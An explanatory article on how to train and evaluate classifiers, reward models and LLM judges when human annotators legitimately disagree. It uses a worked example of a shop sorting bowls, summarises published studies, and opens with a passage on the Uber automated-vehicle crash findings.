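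The NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures to keep them from growing complacent, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors are the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. The NTSB does not include the classification problem in the probable cause, but covers it in a separate finding that Uber did not adequately manage the risks of a system with known limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

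People can see that a woman pushing a bicycle is crossing the road even if they disagree about whether she is a "pedestrian" or a "bicyclist". More labelled examples might have helped the system recognise her. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, so it depends less on getting the label right.

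## How should models be trained and scored when labels legitimately differ?

Suppose the shop has taken better photographs, tightened its guideline and stopped hiring careless annotators, and 60 of 100 people still call the disputed vessel a bowl. The shop needs a program anyway, so it has to choose what the program should learn from this vessel in training and which answers to count as good in testing.

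### One vessel and three answer keys

For the question "Is this a bowl?", the shop could record the majority label, "yes", or a soft label, 60% yes and 40% no. It could also record a *label set*, which lists every answer the shop will accept, here both "yes" and "no".

The table gives the loss for a program that answers "yes" with 99% probability, "no" with 99% probability, or "60% yes". As before, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the program assigned to the recorded label. For the soft label, the loss is averaged over the 100 annotators' labels. For the label set, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the total probability the program assigned to the accepted labels.

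| Recorded as | "Yes" | "No" | "60% yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.51 |
| Soft label | 1.85 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Label set | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of "yes" approaches 100%, so training pushes the program towards certainty. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at exactly 60%. The label set accepts any probability of "yes" here, but if the shop added a third category, "plate", the set would still penalise any probability given to it.

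Majority labels make sense if there is one right answer that most annotators know, or if the shop only wants the more common answer. Soft labels treat the annotators as a sample of the people whose opinions the shop wants to predict. A label set requires someone to decide that both answers are acceptable. A vote can't establish that, since the 40 might be wrong.

Soft labels can help even if the shop only wants the more common answer. Grossmann, Schmarje and Koch (2022), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, generated 15,000 pictures of coloured circles and ellipses, 60% of which were blends of two categories. They knew the proportions of each blend, so their soft labels contained no mistakes. A network trained on these labels identified the main category 91% of the time, compared with 82% for a network trained on the main category alone. With single labels, a network is taught that a shape barely more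 circle than ellipse is as good an example of a circle as a clear one. On images of mouse bone with about 15 labels each, accuracy rose from 62% to 69%, but it varied so much between repetitions that this is weaker evidence.

### A prediction for each annotator

A soft label records how many people disagree, but not who they are. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept this information by training a neural network to predict each annotator's label separately. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. Most of the network learned from all the posts, but each annotator also had a small final part that learned only from their labels. For a new post, the network predicted all 18 labels, and the researchers took the majority label.

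This approach scored 59.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the network flagged. A network trained on majority labels scored 57.3. Eighteen completely separate networks scored only 53.5, presumably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one. They also took seven times as long to train.

The improvement may come from each person's labels being more consistent than majority labels. A vote of three people often misses the answer most people would give, so two nearly identical vessels can get opposite majority labels just because different people labeled them.

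The method needs plenty of labels from each person. It beat majority labels on only two of six emotions in a collection labelled by 82 annotators, some of whom had labelled fewer than 100 texts. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it beat majority labels on four of the six, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses the shortage of labels per person by grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one model per group. This did better than both majority labels and a model for each annotator, and took less computation than a model for each annotator.

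### Choosing a jury

If the shop predicts every annotator's label and counts the votes, the result still depends on who signed up. Suppose half of its annotators are cooks, 90% of whom call the disputed vessel a bowl, and half are café owners, 30% of whom do. Together they give the 60% majority. A panel of three cooks and nine café owners would average 45%, so the majority would not call it a bowl.

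*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) made this choice explicit. Its system also simulates every annotator in a dataset, but the user decides who sits on the jury, such as six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws simulated annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

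In a test, 18 moderators of online communities chose the makeup of simulated juries that judged whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, and this different makeup changed 14% of the classifications. The simulations were far from perfect, with an average error of 0.62 on the rating scale when predicting a juror's rating, but a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone had an average error of 1.05.

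Demographic groups may be a poor guide to opinions, though. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed datasets of hateful and offensive comments while allowing for differences between individual annotators and between comments. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no characteristic such as age or gender had a clear effect on its own, but some had an effect in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. The patterns also varied between datasets. Gordon and colleagues partly avoid this problem by simulating individuals rather than groups, but a moderator still can't assume that six simulated women represent women's views.

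### Declining to answer

The program can also pass difficult vessels to staff. Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop £1 and having staff label a vessel costs 30p. If the program calls the disputed vessel a bowl, 40% of customers will disagree, so the expected cost is 40p and the program should pass the vessel to staff. For a vessel that splits people 90 to 10, the expected cost of giving the majority label is only 10p, so the program should label it itself.

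Predicting each annotator's label separately helps identify the items to pass on. Davani and colleagues measured the variance of the 18 predicted labels for each item, which is 0 when all the predictions agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.049 when the model's answer matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. It also tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence did.

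Passing an item on to a reviewer is most useful if the reviewer can learn something new, for instance by measuring the vessel. Otherwise the shop is only paying to add one more vote to the 100 it already has.

### When to keep all the votes

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out mathematically when a program should learn from every label and when from the majority alone. They assume that all annotators share one boundary and answer less predictably the closer an item is to it. For example, the boundary for bowls might be 12 centimetres, with each annotator calling a vessel of width w a bowl with probability

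1/(1 + e^(−(w − 12)))

The probability is 50% at 12 centimetres, 60% at 12.4 and 88% at 14. The program has to learn both where the boundary is and how steeply the probability rises around it.

If the program assumes the correct type of curve and trains on every label, it can learn both. Its probabilities are then *calibrated*, which means that when it gives "bowl" a probability of 60%, about 60% of annotators say "bowl". Majority labels make the curve look too steep. With 101 annotators per vessel, about 98% of vessels 12.4 centimetres across get the majority label "bowl", so a program trained on those labels will be almost certain that such a vessel is a bowl, even though 40% of people would call it something else. The steepness grows roughly with √m, where m is the number of annotators per vessel, so adding annotators makes the overconfidence worse.

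Majority labels also locate the boundary less precisely. If the shop repeated the whole exercise many times with new vessels, the learned boundary would vary between repetitions. With m labels per vessel, that variance falls as 1/m if the program uses every label, but only as 1/√m if it uses majority labels. Ignoring constant factors, going from 1 label per vessel to 100 therefore cuts the variance to a hundredth with every label and to a tenth with majority labels. The difference arises because a vessel provides little information about the exact boundary unless its label is in some doubt, and with 100 votes per vessel, the majority is in doubt for only about a tenth as many vessels.

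The advantage can reverse if the program's model of the annotators is wrong, perhaps because the true curve has a different shape or some annotators are more reliable than others. Training on every label then leaves an error that extra annotators don't average away, so the variance stops falling as m grows, though more vessels still reduce it. With majority labels, it keeps falling as 1/√m, since the majority depends on which answer is more common and not on the exact shape of the curve. Majority labels are therefore the safer choice for a shop that only wants the right shelf and doesn't understand its annotators well. The probabilities will still be overconfident. (The shop can recover the faster rate if it can first estimate each annotator's curve accurately.)

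Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels each. Both methods made fewer errors with more labels per photograph, but training on every label gave lower error and better calibration. On CIFAR-10H, the collection of tiny photographs with about 50 labels each, they saw little difference at first, because more than 80% of the images had unanimous labels. The difference appeared when they kept only the 441 images with at most 90% agreement.

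The theory makes the strong assumption that annotators share a boundary, so everyone must be undecided at the same width. An annotator who firmly rejects every vessel under 13 centimetres doesn't fit the theory, and the people who ranked sports by different criteria fit it even less well.

The paper also shows that majority labels alone aren't enough to work out how annotators originally split, however many items the dataset contains. Working out the split also requires knowing how many people voted on each item and what the annotators' curve looked like.

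### Fifteen teams and four datasets

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in learning from disagreement. Fifteen teams predicted the share of annotators who would choose each label, and most teams also predicted individual annotators' labels. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference.

The organisers had used the logarithmic loss to score shares in earlier contests, but dropped it because it has counterintuitive properties. For example, the table above shows that the ideal prediction has a loss of 0 for an undisputed vessel but 0.67 for the disputed one. The new scores measure the distance between predicted and recorded shares, so a perfect prediction always scores 0. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is the difference in the "yes" share plus the difference in the "no" share. On the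 disputed vessel, "60% yes" scores 0, a certain "yes" scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and a certain "no" scores 1.2.

The best entry for irony had an average distance of 0.422, which means it misjudged the share of people who found a reply ironic by about 21 percentage points. A baseline that predicted the same typical shares for every item scored 0.518. Having only about five annotators per item limited how far any entry could improve on that. Even if a program correctly predicted that 60% of people would find a reply ironic, the share among five annotators would differ from its prediction by 17 points on average.

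Predicting individual annotators' labels was hard too. For irony, the best system got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than this guess. On the inference items, the best system reduced the error from 0.345 to 0.124. This task was probably easier, because the same four people had labelled all the items and the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations.

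The three systems ranked highest overall predicted individual annotators' labels first and calculated the shares from those predictions. The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped greatly, while demographic details made almost no difference. Some smaller models benefited from demographic details, especially nationality and ethnicity. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well these systems would predict a new annotator's labels.

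### Which response is better?

Developers of chatbots face the same choices when they collect *preference data*. Annotators see two responses to a request and pick the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns from these preferences to score each response, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. In a common version, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the scores. If A scores 0.4 higher than B, about 60% of people should prefer A.

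In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers sorted a sample of the disputed pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an unclear request played a part in about a fifth of each. In one pair, the user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words.

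Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, summarise these results as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. This is a loose reading, because the category they seem to have in mind is for errors in the responses, such as invented facts. It covers 14% of the cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Some annotators may have overlooked these errors, while others may have noticed them and thought them minor. The percentages therefore don't measure how often annotators made mistakes, although they do suggest that most of the disagreement had other causes.

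Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted about as clear a winner for pairs of responses that divided people as for pairs on which people agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. A single score for each response can't distinguish two responses that everyone finds equally good from two where some people strongly prefer one and others strongly prefer the other. They therefore trained a model to predict both an average score and a variance for each response. Given one pair that divided people strongly and one that didn't, the new model identified the divisive pair 61.5% of the time on the MultiPref dataset, while standard models did slightly worse than guessing. The new model predicted which response people preferred as accurately as the standard models did.

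Developers can also train a language model to predict disagreement directly. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a seven-billion-parameter model write out a probability for each possible label, and rewarded it for matching the share of annotators who chose each one. On ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, this reduced the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares from 0.375 before training to 0.181, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on majority labels instead increased the distance to 0.477, making the model worse at predicting how people divide. Training on shares also improved the model's accuracy on the majority label, from 69.9% to 76.8%. On a collection of emotional speech with far fewer labels per item, the distance fell only from 0.580 to 0.544.

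Wu and colleagues also multiplied the rewards for each item by a measure of how much people disagreed about it, so that the model would learn more from disputed items. They credit this with part of the improvement, since accuracy was 73.6% without it. That explanation is doubtful. The training method compares the model's answers to an item only with one another and then rescales the differences, which should mostly cancel the effect of multiplying all the item's rewards by the same number.

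### Checking a model that judges other models

Language models often replace people as judges of a chatbot's responses. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. When people were divided between a response that did what the user asked and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a developer tells a chatbot to refuse whenever a sizeable minority would object, the chatbot will lose points for doing so. The researchers suggest removing divisive requests from general tests of ability. Removing them makes the tests fairer, but developers would then need another way to check how their chatbots handle such requests.

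Developers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its answers with people's majority labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* how this can select the wrong judge when more than one rating is reasonable. The problem starts when people must choose a single answer, because those who find two answers reasonable have to drop one.

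Suppose people and two model judges assess whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, and each judge repeats the assessment many times. The first three columns of the table show how often they find only one answer reasonable and how often they find both reasonable.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Choose "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
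| Judge A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Judge B | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |

People who find both answers reasonable choose "toxic" 60% of the time, so the overall share choosing "toxic" is 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%. Judge A rates the same answers as reasonable as people do, but when both are reasonable it chooses "toxic" only 20% of the time, for a total of 40%. The usual comparison therefore favours Judge B, which matches people's forced choices exactly. But if the company blocks any reply that at least 70% of people could reasonably call toxic, it should block this one, because 30% + 50% = 80% could. Judge A would lead the company to block the reply, while Judge B would let it through.

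Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity and found that the judge chosen by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. One remedy is to ask people to select every answer they find reasonable, and another is to add a "maybe" option and tell people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Existing datasets mostly contain forced choices, and researchers can't work out from these which answers people found reasonable without knowing how they choose when both seem reasonable. The researchers' mathematical model assumes that everyone chooses in the same way and makes mistakes equally often, which simplifies the problem but is unlikely to be true.

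### Mistakes, small panels and right answers

Keeping every label also keeps accidental mistakes, so a program trained on soft labels will be a little unsure even about vessels that nobody disputes. A majority vote would remove nearly all of these mistakes, but the shop can catch some of them with control items and written reasons before it calculates each label's share. Even Xu and colleagues, who argue that preserving people's differences is valuable in itself, accept that those differences are still hard to separate from errors in practice.

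Small panels are a more serious problem. Three annotators will often agree by chance about a vessel that divides people, making it look undisputed. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, note that standard tests for two opposing camps are unreliable with about five annotators per item. They propose a simpler index for rating scales. It is twice the smaller of the shares at the two ends, multiplied by the share of ratings outside the middle. The index is 1 if half the people choose each end, and 0 if one end is empty.

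The index is easy to calculate, but it is unreliable when there are few annotators. Suppose five people label an item, and each chooses the high end with probability 0.6 and the low end otherwise. The index will be 0.8 about 58% of the time and 0 about 9% of the time. Zhang and Çöltekin found that their models underestimated the index for the most divided texts, as expected if some of those divisions were due to chance.

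This matters less for training than for testing, because a program can pool the labels of similar vessels during training. A test that scores the program on each vessel's share requires that share to be accurate. A shop with a limited budget could therefore buy one or two labels for most of its training photographs and save the large panels for a small test set.

Some questions have a right answer however much people disagree. Suppose a mark on a photograph of a retina is dust, but 60% of annotators call it a sign of disease. A soft label of 60% accurately records their guesses, but a diagnostic program shouldn't learn to repeat them. The label also isn't a reliable estimate of the probability of disease, because marks that 60% of annotators call disease may be disease more or less often than that. Until a better photograph or a medical test settles what such marks are, developers should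 leave them out of any evaluation of the program's accuracy.

When labels depend on opinion, someone still has to choose whose opinion to use. A jury makes this choice visible, whereas soft labels leave it to whoever recruited the annotators. Xu and colleagues compare collecting preferences to running a survey, in which researchers first define the population they want to describe and then recruit people to match it. They cite an analysis which found that developers of major language models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. A representative sample isn't always the best choice, though, since a moderator may reasonably give more weight to the people whom abusive comments target.

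The shop can put each vessel on only one shelf, whichever method it uses. Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions for later judges to consult. The shop could likewise put the vessel with the bowls and keep all 100 labels, with a record of who gave them. If it later opens a branch for café owners, it can recount the labels with different weights.
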